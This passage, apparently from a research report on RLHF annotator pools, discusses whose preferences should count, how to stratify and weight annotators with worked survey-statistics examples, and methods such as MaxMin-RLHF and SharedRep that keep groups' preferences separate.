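In the evidence model, the developer uses labels to learn a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a community standard, such as whether people would find a joke offensive.

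In the authority model, annotators decide what the system should do, and the developer has reason to comply even if it disagrees. Coyne compares these annotators to a "mini-legislature". Their authority comes from who they are, not from whether they find the right answer, so they must be a random or representative sample of the public. The developer must also agree to accept their decisions.

The models imply different pools for the two tasks:

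| Model | Does this code work? | Religious or secular reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who apply the developer's coding standards | People who apply the developer's policy on religion |
| Evidence about a fact | Skilled programmers | Nobody, because there is no agreed fact to find |
| Evidence about a community | A poor fit, because opinion can't make code run | A sample that mirrors the community |
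| Authority | A poor fit, for the same reason | A random sample of the public |

A representative pool could do harm on the coding task. Suppose a program looks tidy but contains a subtle bug, and each member of the public has a 40 per cent chance of judging it correctly. A majority vote of 25 people would then be right only about 15 per cent of the time, and a larger pool would do worse. People often cite Condorcet's jury theorem in favour of large groups, but its conclusion that more voters give better results depends on each voter being more likely to be right than wrong and judging independently.

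Some factual questions do call for a varied pool of raters. Coyne points out that people in a particular situation may foresee harms that outsiders miss. Black raters were much more likely than white raters to call the chatbot's reply about a "lynching tree" unsafe, and they may have recognised a danger that others overlooked. To catch such harms, a pool needs enough people from each background, but their shares don't have to match the population's.

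The condolence message is harder to classify. If a company only wants to know what its users find comforting, it can survey a representative sample of them, as in an opinion poll. If it is deciding whether a chatbot should bring up faith at all, Coyne's criteria allow either extension or authority, because reasonable people disagree and no independent standard settles the question. Extension keeps responsibility clearly with the company, which also has an interest in how its product talks, but it lets a few designers make a decision that affects many people. Coyne would generally leave matters of style to developers and political controversies to the public.

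An unbalanced pool is therefore not always a mistake. Under the extension model, annotators should judge much as the developer's staff would, and Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category. Someone who objects that its contractors didn't represent the public is really objecting to OpenAI's researchers setting the standard.

Problems also arise when companies mix the models. A company that recruits a representative sample and then removes people who disagree with its staff defeats the purpose of the sample. If it advertises public input but keeps control, it can appear to share responsibility for harm that is still its own. Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities. Programmers could then judge whether a coding answer is correct, while other people judge its tone.

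### Choosing a target population

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the question of whose views count "standing". Developers have to settle it before they collect any views. They can't leave it to a vote, because they would first have to decide who could vote. American women, for example, gained the right to vote when men voted to give it to them.

The choice can reverse the majority. In 2025, Pew asked people whether it is necessary to believe in God to be moral and have good values. In the US, 31 per cent said yes, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have become less likely to say belief in God is needed*. In India, 85 per cent did, as *Fewer Americans say belief in God is needed for morality* (2026), a news report on the survey, notes. The middle rows below combine these two figures for a hypothetical chatbot that people use in both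 countries:

| Target population | Share who say belief in God is necessary |
|---|---|
| American adults | 31% |
| Users, if 80% are American and 20% Indian | 42% |
| Users, if half are from each country | 58% |
| Both countries' people, with about four Indians to each American | 74% |
| Indian adults | 85% |

The majority answer changes once Indians make up more than about 35 per cent of the target population. These answers are only a rough guide to what people want from a chatbot, since someone who thinks morality requires belief in God may still prefer a secular condolence message.

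For that message, it is reasonable for the labels to represent users' preferences, because users will read it. But users are not a neutral sample. If religious people avoid a chatbot because it sounds secular, labels that represent its remaining users will help keep it sounding secular.

The citizens of one country are a better target for questions they decide together, such as how a chatbot should discuss a referendum. However, a company that used the same model everywhere would then apply one country's preferences to all the others. Targeting the whole world gives every person equal weight, but it can override local majorities. Most people in the Netherlands have no religion, yet a model that followed a worldwide majority might give them religious replies.

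In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) start from everyone a system affects, including people who never use it. They suggest choosing a representative subset of these people, much as organisers do for a citizens' assembly. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car whose passengers want to travel fast, although everyone else has to live with the extra pollution. If the car learns only from its passengers, other people have no say in how fast it goes.

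The drawback is that affected people can be hard to identify or consult. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and future generations can't provide labels. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that other people might have to represent small children. Once a company has chosen a target population, recruiting and weighting labelers to match it is a separate, statistical problem.

### Maximum equal approval

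Even a representative pool tends to favour the larger of two equally united sides. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes another standard for controversial topics, maximum equal approval. Under this standard, the best answer is one that the same percentage of people on each side accept, with that percentage as high as possible. The purpose is to give opponents a source of information they all trust.

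To apply the standard, researchers ask each side separately about several answers. They discard an answer if another one gets more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. From the remaining answers, they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested the idea with 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, including abortion and gun control. Participants stated their own position on an issue and then rated an AI answer on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1. Some of the answers argued for one side, and others gave each side a short paragraph. The table shows the average scores for answers written by GPT-5.4, along with what pooling everyone's scores would produce in two different populations:

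| Answer | Liberal side | Conservative side | Pooled, if sides are equal | Pooled, if 90% are liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Balanced | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Conservative | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

When the sides are equal, pooling and equal approval both select the balanced answer. Pooling switches to a one-sided answer only when that side makes up more than about 78 per cent of the pool. When 90 per cent of people are liberal, a perfectly representative pool therefore selects the liberal answer, but equal approval still selects the balanced one.

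Ordinary preference labels protect less against an unbalanced pool than these ratings do, because they don't record how strong a preference is. If every liberal slightly preferred the liberal answer to the balanced one, even a narrow liberal majority could make the liberal answer win.

Equal approval doesn't require a representative pool, because researchers measure each side separately. They need enough people on both sides to get reliable figures, and they must record which side each person is on.

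The balanced answer came closest to the standard on 12 of the 20 issues. It did worst on abortion among conservatives, whose approval was 26 per cent lower than for an answer that took their side. Some participants also objected to balance itself. One wrote that there were not two sides to consider on school vouchers because the other side was simply wrong.

Requiring equal approval from liberals and conservatives can mean satisfying far fewer people. Suppose one answer satisfies 40 per cent of each group, while another satisfies 80 per cent of liberals and 39 per cent of conservatives. An equal-approval rule would select the first, although the second would satisfy twice as many liberals and almost as many conservatives.

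The standard also gives members of a small side more influence. If a side contains 5 per cent of the population, each of its members counts as much as 19 people on the other side. Stray and colleagues consider this a useful protection for minorities, but it makes the choice of sides very important. They suggest choosing the sides by proportional representation. If an answer has room for four sides, for instance, any like-minded group with at least a quarter of the population gets a place, and the sides then count equally.

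### The case against matching preferences

Proportional representation and equal approval both accept people's preferences as they are. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that developers shouldn't, because many common preferences are prejudiced or rest on false beliefs. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think a proper upbringing requires physical punishment, and surveys in which majorities in many countries reject homosexuality. In their view, a system that represents every group's usual view of gender roles or outsiders offers a choice of biases rather than removing bias.

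They also argue that approval is a poor test of quality. People tend to reward answers that match their own views, and non-experts judge legal, medical and coding answers partly by how fluent and confident the answers sound. A more representative pool of non-experts would have the same weakness.

Kazeev and Phan want developers to aim for competence within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Developers would judge a business plan, for example, by whether the business succeeds. People's preferences would still decide questions with no outside standard, as long as neither answer breaks those limits. On this view, tests should decide whether code works, and preferences can decide between the two condolence messages.

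*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also rejects simply adding up preferences. It proposes instead that the people concerned negotiate standards for AI systems. Kazeev and Phan reply that prejudiced negotiators could agree on prejudiced standards.

### Someone still chooses the values

Kazeev and Phan accept that their own standards come from a particular tradition. They defend those standards by arguing that accuracy depends on reality, not on what a population prefers. This is convincing for code, which either runs correctly or doesn't, but less so for prejudice. They acknowledge that views on gender roles have no external benchmark. They also note that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex activity, yet they define lawfulness as predictable rules, a standard that a discriminatory law can meet. Rejecting such a law takes a further moral judgement.

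Removing prejudiced annotators from a pool raises the same difficulty. Baum points out that a developer who excludes people with bad values must first define bad values, and that ideas about who is unfit to take part have changed over time. Staying out of the argument doesn't solve this either. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that even inaction can favour one side.

Companies currently make most of these choices. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of the PRISM data, describes the companies' power to define truth and appropriate behaviour for a global audience as "private, unaccountable sovereignty". It calls for regulation and wider public participation.

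Andre Steingrüber and Kevin Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain why experts can't easily replace public participation. Reasonable people disagree about values, and even about whether correct answers exist, so developers can't easily justify building in particular values on the grounds that they are correct. Public participation might make a choice legitimate when nobody can prove it right.

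Participation has limits too, because any procedure needs rules, such as one person, one vote, that some people may reasonably reject. Values that everyone can accept may also be too vague to guide a model. Steingrüber and Baum therefore favour combining expert judgement with public input, and making sure people can avoid any single AI system.

They argue that a model's values coerce users only if those users can't easily switch to another model, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't stop anyone from buying meat elsewhere. Religious users may have few alternatives, since almost all of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned secular in English.

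## How can an annotator pool be stratified and weighted?

A company can correct an unbalanced annotator pool by stratification, which means dividing the target population into groups and recruiting a set number of annotators from each. It can also use weighting, or counting some annotators' labels more than others'. Both methods correct imbalances only along the divisions that the company measures, and weighting makes the results less precise.

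Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, compare building a preference dataset to running a survey, and recommend that developers borrow survey researchers' methods. A full procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the target population and a source for its make-up, such as a census.
2. Find out which divisions predict labels on the prompts concerned.
3. Set a quota (a required number of annotators) for each group.
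4. Recruit until every quota is full, using several channels if one website doesn't reach everyone.
5. Cap the number of labels per person.
6. Weight the labels to correct whatever imbalance remains.
7. Check the trained reward model against new labels from the target population.

Even the first step involves a choice, because official population statistics can differ. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared one million invented Korean profiles with several official counts. By sex, age and province, any group's share could differ by up to 1.81 percentage points from the April 2026 population register, but by only up to 0.56 points from the 2024 census of Korean nationals. Most annotator pools have far larger imbalances, but a company should still record which statistics it used.

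### Finding the divisions that matter

A company can find the relevant divisions by running a pilot study in which people from many backgrounds label the same comparisons. The responses being compared have to differ in the values they express, or the pilot will miss disagreements about values. The company can then measure how much of the disagreement lies between groups.

Some divisions will appear to matter by chance. If a company tests ten divisions on 20 topics, about ten of the 200 tests will pass the usual 5 per cent threshold even if no division has any effect. The company should therefore confirm its findings with a second set of annotators.

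Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, selected groups in a similar way for a dataset built from surveys of people's values. They calculated how much of the variation in survey answers each combination of traits explained, and weighed this against the number of groups it would create. They chose sex, four age bands and three levels of education, which make 24 groups. A company should make the same comparison using preference labels, because a trait that predicts survey answers may not predict labels.

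Whether weighting works depends largely on which traits are used to divide the pool. Song and Hong cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias. Dataset builders often balance their pools on age, gender and ethnicity because population figures for these traits are easy to find, but they may not be the traits that best predict labels.

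### Calculating the weights

Suppose a company has 800 secular and 200 religious annotators, but its target population is 40 per cent secular and 60 per cent religious. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply the standard survey formula to annotators:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the pool

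| Group | Annotators | Share of pool | Share of target | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 800 | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 400 |
| Religious | 200 | 20% | 60% | 3 | 600 |

If 60 per cent of secular annotators and 40 per cent of religious ones choose the secular reply, that reply gets 56 per cent of the unweighted labels. After weighting, it gets 240 weighted votes from each group (400 × 0.6 and 600 × 0.4), for a total of 480 out of 1,000, or 48 per cent, which is the correct figure for the target population.

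The correction has a cost, because 200 people now supply 60 per cent of the weighted votes. If those 200 happen to be unusual, the result will be too. A formula named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 2,000 (800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9), so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500. The weighted pool of 1,000 people is only as precise as 500 equally weighted people. Its margin of error on a single comparison is about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.1 if all 1,000 were weighted equally.

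The loss grows quickly as a group's share of the pool shrinks. If the pool contained only 20 religious annotators, each would need a weight of 30, and the effective sample size would fall to about 55. Weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the pool.

Recruiting to quota avoids this loss. A pool of 400 secular and 600 religious annotators needs no weights and has the precision of 1,000 people. A smaller pool of 200 secular and 300 religious annotators would be as precise as the weighted pool of 1,000. It requires 100 more religious annotators but 600 fewer secular ones, so it costs less unless a religious annotator is more than six times as expensive to recruit as a secular one. Weighting is therefore best for correcting the small imbalances that remain after recruitment.

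Weighting can make an estimate worse when groups barely differ, because the random error it adds outweighs the bias it removes. In the pool of 1,000, weighting improves the estimate for a single comparison, on average, only if the gap between secular and religious annotators exceeds about 4 points. With 100 annotators in the same proportions, the gap would have to exceed about 12 points. Many of the gaps researchers have found between groups' labels are smaller than that.

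### Limiting each person's influence

These calculations assume that everyone supplies the same number of labels. If they don't, the company can divide each person's weight by the number of labels they supplied. Each label would then have a weight of 0.01 if it came from a religious annotator with a weight of 3 and 300 labels, and 0.05 if it came from a secular annotator with a weight of 0.5 and ten labels. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) use this adjustment in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* and call it "one person, one voice".

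A cap is still useful, because a company that divides the weights this way has already paid for all 300 labels. That money would usually be better spent on labels from more people, since 300 labels from one person still represent only that person's preferences.

### When there are too many groups

Each added division multiplies the number of groups. Three classes, four religious groups, two genders and two values groups make 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations, which survey researchers call cells. A company that needs the same cells in five countries needs 240 in total.

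Even ten people per cell would require 2,400 annotators. Community Alignment's 3,603 annotators would average only 15 per cell, and many cells would contain far fewer because some combinations are rare.

If every cell contains enough people, the company can weight each cell to its share of the population, a method called cell poststratification. Song and Hong could do this with 204 cells because they had a million profiles and no empty cells. An annotator pool will seldom be large enough for this.

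Raking avoids the problem by matching one division at a time. Suppose the 1,000 annotators also differ by education, and 40 per cent of the target population are graduates. The company first adjusts the weights to match the target for religion, then the target for education. The second adjustment moves the religious shares slightly off target, so the company repeats both steps until the weights barely change.

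| Group | Annotators | After matching religion | After matching education | Final weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular graduates | 500 | 250 | 182 | 190 |
| Secular non-graduates | 300 | 150 | 200 | 210 |
| Religious graduates | 100 | 300 | 218 | 210 |
| Religious non-graduates | 100 | 300 | 400 | 390 |

The final totals are 400 secular people and 400 graduates, as required. Matching education as well reduces the effective sample size from 500 to about 459.

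For the four divisions above, raking needs only 11 population figures per country (3 + 4 + 2 + 2) instead of 48. But it can get the totals for combinations of traits wrong. If 30 per cent of the target population were secular graduates, the correct total for that group would be 300. Raking would still give 190, because it matches the overall shares of secular people and graduates but keeps the association between the two traits found in the pool. This matters most when cleavages reinforce each other more strongly in the population than among annotators.

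### Estimating small groups with a model

Multilevel regression with poststratification handles small cells by using information from similar ones. The regression step uses each cell's own labels and the general pattern across groups to estimate how that cell would label a comparison. The fewer labels a cell has, the more its estimate relies on the general pattern.

Suppose a cell contains four people, and all four choose the secular reply. The raw figure is 100 per cent, but four people are weak evidence. If similar cells average 50 per cent and the model gives that average as much weight as 16 people, its estimate for the cell is 60 per cent ((4 × 100 + 16 × 50) / 20).

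To poststratify, researchers multiply each cell's estimate by that cell's share of the target population and add up the results. A developer could then train a reward model to match these adjusted percentages instead of the raw labels.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* applies a version of this method to 23,404 people in the US and the UK, who compared 28 AI systems in conversations on topics of their choice. Its statistical model gives each system a general score, then adjusts it for the annotator's age, ethnicity and politics. The researchers then average the adjustments using census data to estimate how the whole population would rank the systems.

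Rankings differed most by age. On average, a system's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One of Mistral's models came second among British people under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. A company that balanced its pool only on politics and ethnicity could therefore miss a larger division. However, these comparisons were between whole systems, and politics might matter more when two replies express opposing values.

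The method depends on assumptions about how traits combine. If young Republicans want something that neither young people nor Republicans generally want, adjusting for age and politics separately will miss it. A model can include such combinations, but estimating them requires more data.

### Identity or values

A company can define its groups by identity, such as religion or class, or by people's answers to a short questionnaire about their values. Identity is easier to use because population figures often exist. But members of a group differ widely, and those who do online labelling may not be typical.

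In a hypothetical example, 60 per cent of the target population is religious, and the company has matched that share exactly. People with traditional values choose a religious reply 70 per cent of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30 per cent of the time, whatever their religion. But annotators hold traditional values less often than other people do:

| | Religious people with traditional values | Secular people with traditional values | Everyone with traditional values | Choices of the religious reply |
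|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 70% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Annotator pool | 50% | 10% | 34% | 44% |

The pool is perfectly balanced on religion and still underestimates support for the religious reply by six points. Quotas for traditional values would remove the error, because in this example values determine the labels and religion affects the labels only through values.

Sorting people into values clusters explains much more of their disagreement in surveys than sorting them by religion does, but this may not hold for real labels, because survey answers can be a poor guide to them. In PRISM, the qualities that people said they wanted from AI were only weakly related to the reasons they gave for choosing replies. A pilot study should therefore test whether the values questionnaire predicts labels, as well as whether the identities do.

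To stratify or weight annotators by their values, the company also needs to know how common those values are in the target population, which censuses don't measure. The simplest solution is to copy questions word for word from a nationally representative survey, such as the World Values Survey, since a small change in wording can alter people's answers. Applicants might also misreport their values if they learn which answers get them work.

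A company could combine the two approaches by setting quotas for a few identities, asking everyone the values questions after recruitment, and using the answers to adjust the weights. Applicants would then have no reason to give false answers to get the job.

### Why countries and topics need different groups

The same list of groups won't work in every country. In Nigeria, for example, ethnicity is more closely tied to people's values than religion is. In South Korea, religion is very closely tied to them and ethnicity hardly at all. Party is useful in the US but is only weakly tied to people's values in Brazil.

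A category with the same name can mean different things in different countries. When Zhang and colleagues balanced their samples on ethnicity, they used census-style racial categories in the US and Brazil. French and Italian official statistics include little data on ethnicity, so the researchers used immigration status in France and nationality in Italy. In India, they distinguished mainly between Indo-Aryan and Dravidian people.

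How much a pool's makeup matters also depends on the topic. When Taubenfeld and colleagues asked people to choose between two actions in everyday situations, the choices were consistent across the nationalities, ages and genders they recorded, so quotas for those traits would probably have changed little. But Black and white Americans disagreed sharply about whether a chatbot's reply about a "lynching tree" was safe, so the racial mix of a pool could decide a label like that.

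A company can't recruit a new pool for every topic, but it can recruit one varied pool, record the traits that might matter, and calculate separate weights for each topic. For example, it could weight the same person's labels by religion on prompts about grief and by age on prompts about retirement.

### How PRISM and Community Alignment balanced their samples

PRISM recruited people through the research website Prolific, which could match samples to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender only in the UK and the US, and only with at least 300 people per country. The resulting samples were still somewhat skewed, and PRISM partly corrected this afterwards.

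For the rest of the world, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* used 33 separate studies, each limited to one country. It set quotas so that each region had a similar number of participants, and balanced men and women where possible. The paper acknowledges that the full sample is still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

Zhang and colleagues gave a recruitment company targets for age, gender, ethnicity and education in five countries. The company could usually invite the right mix of people, but those who accepted and finished the work didn't match the targets. The researchers therefore ran a second round of recruitment aimed at the groups they had missed. They then used an algorithm designed for citizens' assemblies to pick a subset in each country that was balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not education.

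The subsets came within five percentage points of the targets for age, gender and ethnicity, except in France and Italy, where the share of people over 55 was off by five to ten points. Matching these traits excluded many annotators. The American subset kept 350 of 672, and the French one 225 of 505.

It also did almost nothing to traits that the researchers hadn't matched, as the American figures show:

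| American annotators | Full sample | Balanced subset |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 or over | 12% | 18% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 7% | 14% |
| Some or all of a graduate degree | 42% | 41% |
| Left-leaning | 33% | 34% |
| Right-leaning | 17% | 15% |

Left-leaning annotators outnumbered right-leaning ones by about two to one before balancing and by slightly more afterwards, so the balanced subset was not politically balanced. The researchers did not set a target for political balance, and American users of generative AI may themselves lean left.

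Missing answers also make weighting harder. In the full American sample, 18 per cent of annotators declined to give their ethnicity, so a company couldn't tell how to weight them by ethnicity.

### Does balancing change the trained model?

Sana and colleagues tested balancing on PRISM's data by setting quotas to match American adults on seven traits: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 of the 1,394 available people, and those 145 had supplied about a tenth of the comparisons. Only 56 of them were in the US, because the researchers drew on people from every country to fill the quotas.

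The researchers chose the panel by lottery, as organisers often do for citizens' assemblies. They also tried keeping the whole annotator pool and weighting each person by their chance of being drawn. After training Llama models on each version, they had GPT-5.2 rank the models' answers by how well they followed 75 principles. About 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on these principles in an earlier project.

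| Models compared | How often the first did better |
|---|---|
| Panel and everyone unweighted | 62% |
| Everyone weighted and everyone unweighted | 52% |
| Panel and PRISM's own balanced American sample | 58% |

These results favour balancing, but the effect of weighting was very small. The panel's larger advantage is hard to interpret. Sana and colleagues prove that, averaged over many lotteries, training on a panel has the same objective as training on everyone with these weights. The gap between 62 and 52 per cent therefore probably comes from something other than a more representative mix. They drew only one panel, which may have done well by chance. The panel's model was also trained on the same few comparisons many times, although it still came first when they shortened its training.

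The 52 per cent figure doesn't isolate the effect of balance either, because the weighted version gave each person equal influence before applying the weights, while the unweighted version gave more influence to people who made more comparisons.

Eckman and colleagues isolated the effect of an unbalanced pool by simulating annotators. In their simulated population, half the people were more likely than the other half to call a tweet offensive. They trained one classifier on a balanced pool and others on pools in which the less sensitive annotators outnumbered the more sensitive ones by two or three to one. To correct the two-to-one imbalance, they duplicated the more sensitive annotators' labels, which has the same effect as giving those labels a weight of 2.

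With the correction, the classifier became about as accurate as the one trained on the balanced pool at predicting how many people would find a tweet offensive. For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, the correction clearly helped only on tweets that divided people.

A standard accuracy score barely differed between the balanced and unbalanced pools, because it measures only whether the classifier picked the right side. Pool imbalance mostly changed the predicted percentages. In the last step, a company should therefore check those percentages, as well as the winners, against a new sample of annotators. When its reward model predicts that 70 per cent of people will choose a reply, about 70 per cent of the new sample should choose it. The new annotators should come from a different source if possible, because people recruited through the same website may be unusual in the same ways.

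### Turning value surveys into labels

Agarwal and colleagues built PLURAL without recruiting annotators. They started from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines nationally representative surveys of 156,658 people in 92 countries. Their first release covers 100 respondents in each of 20 countries and contains about 500,000 synthetic comparisons.

They kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to behave or what goals are worth pursuing, and dropped 18 on matters such as whether elections are fair. For each respondent and each group of questions, a language model received the person's answers and background, then invented five situations in which someone might ask an AI for advice. For each situation, it wrote one reply that fitted the person's answers and one that went against them. For instance, someone who values family far above leisure might "prefer" advice to cancel a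 holiday and help a relative.

PLURAL's respondents come from representative samples, and its paired replies always differ in values, but nobody chose between the replies. PLURAL assumes that people want an AI to give advice that matches their survey answers, and that link from values to labels is one of the weakest steps in the argument about cleavages. Even if a sample of 100 matches a country's mix of age, sex and education, its margin of error on a yes-or-no question is about ten points.

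Agarwal and colleagues trained separate Llama models for five countries and compared them with national profiles from an independent study of managers' values. Training reduced the average error by 16 per cent (Japan) to 28 per cent (India). The researchers also asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which reply was more typical of their country's values, not which they wanted. They picked the trained model's reply about 66 per cent of the time.

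Representative data moved the trained models in the right direction, but they also remained much more alike than the countries are, with only about 18 per cent of the real variation between national profiles.

### What stratification cannot correct

Quotas and weights can't add people whom recruiters never reached. Because Community Alignment required some English, a quota for Brazilian manual workers would have included only those who knew some English, and giving them more weight would have amplified any differences between them and other Brazilian manual workers. More varied recruitment can reduce this problem, and a values questionnaire can reveal part of it.

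A balanced pool also can't express a preference that none of the candidate responses reflect, so the company has to generate varied responses for the balance to matter.

Balancing also leaves the pooling rule unchanged. In the example with 1,000 annotators, weighting shifts the greater risk of losing from the religious majority of the target population to its secular minority. Even in a perfectly representative pool, the Borda count can rank another reply above the one most people prefer when there are three or more replies.

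## Can training keep groups' preferences separate instead of pooling them?

Developers can train a model without merging everyone's labels into one score, but they then have to decide whose preferences to follow when groups disagree. Researchers have proposed several methods and tested most of them on simulated annotators.

Stratification changes who supplies the labels, but training still merges them into one score per reply, and these scores rank the replies roughly as a Borda count would. Keeping every conflicting rating, as Ali and colleagues did, also produces a single pooled model.

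### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a separate reward model for each group, then train the chatbot to please whichever group is least satisfied. The objective is:

maximise over π: [minimum over u of E(r_u)] − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is a possible version of the chatbot, u is a group, and E(r_u) is the average score that group u's reward model gives to the chatbot's replies. KL measures how far the chatbot has moved from its earlier behaviour, π_ref, and β sets how heavily training penalises that change. Training repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the chatbot to raise that score.

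Suppose secular and religious people would score three condolence messages as follows:

| Reply | Secular people | Religious people | Average if 80% are secular | Lower of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 2 |
| Mentions both faith and time | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Religious | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 2 |

The secular reply does better on average, but MaxMin selects the reply that mentions both. MaxMin would select that reply whatever the sizes of the two groups, and so would Stray's standard of maximum equal approval.

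Chakraborty and colleagues justify the method with what they call an impossibility result. They compare a chatbot trained on pooled labels with one trained for a single group, and measure how much satisfaction that group loses. In simplified form, they prove that:

loss ≥ C × ε × (1 − η)

C combines several technical constants, ε measures how much the group's preferences differ from everyone else's, and η is the group's share of the labels. If ε is above zero, the minimum loss disappears only when the group supplies all the labels. Balancing the pool still helps, since raising a group's share from 10 to 50 per cent lowers the minimum loss by 44 per cent.

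MaxMin has the same problem because it also produces one chatbot for everyone. If two groups want different replies, no single chatbot can be ideal for both, and MaxMin changes which group loses out.

To use the method, a developer has to know or infer each annotator's group. Chakraborty and colleagues infer it with an algorithm similar to k-means. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their labels, retrains each reward model on its new members, and repeats. The developer doesn't need to know anyone's religion or class, but does have to know which labels came from the same person and choose the number of groups.

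In the main test, GPT-4 played the annotators. When the two simulated groups were equally large, a pooled reward model predicted the second group's choices 70 per cent of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, the figure fell to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then trained chatbots and had GPT-4 compare their replies with those of the original model:

| Training method | Wins according to the first group's preferences | Wins according to the second group's preferences |
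|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Pooled, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Pooled, first group ten times as large | 55.1% | 45.1% |

MaxMin did better for the second group without harming the first. The fairest comparison is with the equal pool, because MaxMin's training data also appears to have had equal groups. On that comparison, the second group gained eight points here and two or three points in tests with two other pairs of groups. Each test used only 50 prompts, so any one of these gains could be due to chance.

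MaxMin also compares reward scores between groups, although a score has no meaning on its own. If the secular group's scores were all ten points higher, the religious group would always look worse off, and training would serve only the religious group. Developers therefore need a common reference point. For instance, they could set each group's average score for the original chatbot's replies to zero, so that MaxMin maximises the smallest improvement among the groups.

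### When the worst-off group is also small

A reward model trained on only a few labels will be inaccurate, so MaxMin can fail the small groups that most need protection. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated one of the original MaxMin experiments with minorities of different sizes. The minority had to supply about 20 per cent of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

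Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, keeps the same objective but learns the groups' reward models together. Everyone's labels help the system learn a set of shared traits, such as correctness or brevity, and each group's own labels determine how much weight that group gives to each trait. In theory, the error in a group's scores depends on the total number of labels instead of the group's own. For a group that supplies 1 per cent of the labels, this makes the upper limit on that error roughly ten times lower.

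Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the developer knows each annotator's group, although a clustering algorithm could supply a guess. They tested the method on school maths problems with two simulated groups. Both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted short ones and the minority mainly wanted detailed, step-by-step reasoning. These are the minority's average scores:

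| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin | SharedRep |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.27 |

SharedRep was better for small minorities and slightly worse for larger ones. MaxMin scored lower with a 5 per cent minority than with a 1 per cent one, which suggests the results vary a good deal by chance. In a second task, completing film reviews, SharedRep gave the minority higher scores at every minority size tested. When the minority supplied 20 per cent of the data, the majority's score also rose, from 0.52 to 0.75.

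SharedRep did less well in a third test, where the majority cared mostly about harmlessness, the minority cared only about helpfulness, and the majority was worse off. With a 1 per cent minority, SharedRep lowered the majority's average score from −0.12 to −0.33, although the objective is meant to protect whichever group is worst off. But the majority's win rate against a reference model rose slightly, from 41 to 43 per cent.

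Sharing helps only if the groups have traits in common; otherwise, the method becomes ordinary MaxMin. Religious and secular people probably agree that a condolence message should be kind and clear, so a reward model could learn about kindness from pooled labels. Those labels would reveal much less about how a small religious group wants a chatbot to mention God.

### Separate reward models without a final compromise

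*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) proposes Preference-Aware RLHF, which sorts annotators into clusters by the content and length of the replies they preferred, then trains one reward model per cluster. The method requires a record of which labels came from the same person, but not that person's identity.

One study compared a pooled reward model with separate models on 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters. A third of the raters preferred concise replies, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones. The pooled model predicted 46.9 per cent of the choices correctly, and the separate models predicted 67.9 per cent. The gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

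The pooled model did worse than a coin toss, so it was a weak baseline. The test shows that pooling can fail when preferences conflict, but not how a large group outweighs a small one, because each of the three groups had 20 raters. The clusters only partly matched the true groups, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance.

Gopinadh and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on these scores. A company that did would still have to choose one of the reward models or combine them, because an answer can't be both short and long.

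### Estimating a spread of scores

Many datasets don't record who supplied which label. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues developed, can still find signs of disagreement in them. Instead of one score per reply, the reward model estimates a range of scores that different people might give. In the simplest version, the range is a bell curve with a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. The chance that an annotator prefers reply a to reply b is:

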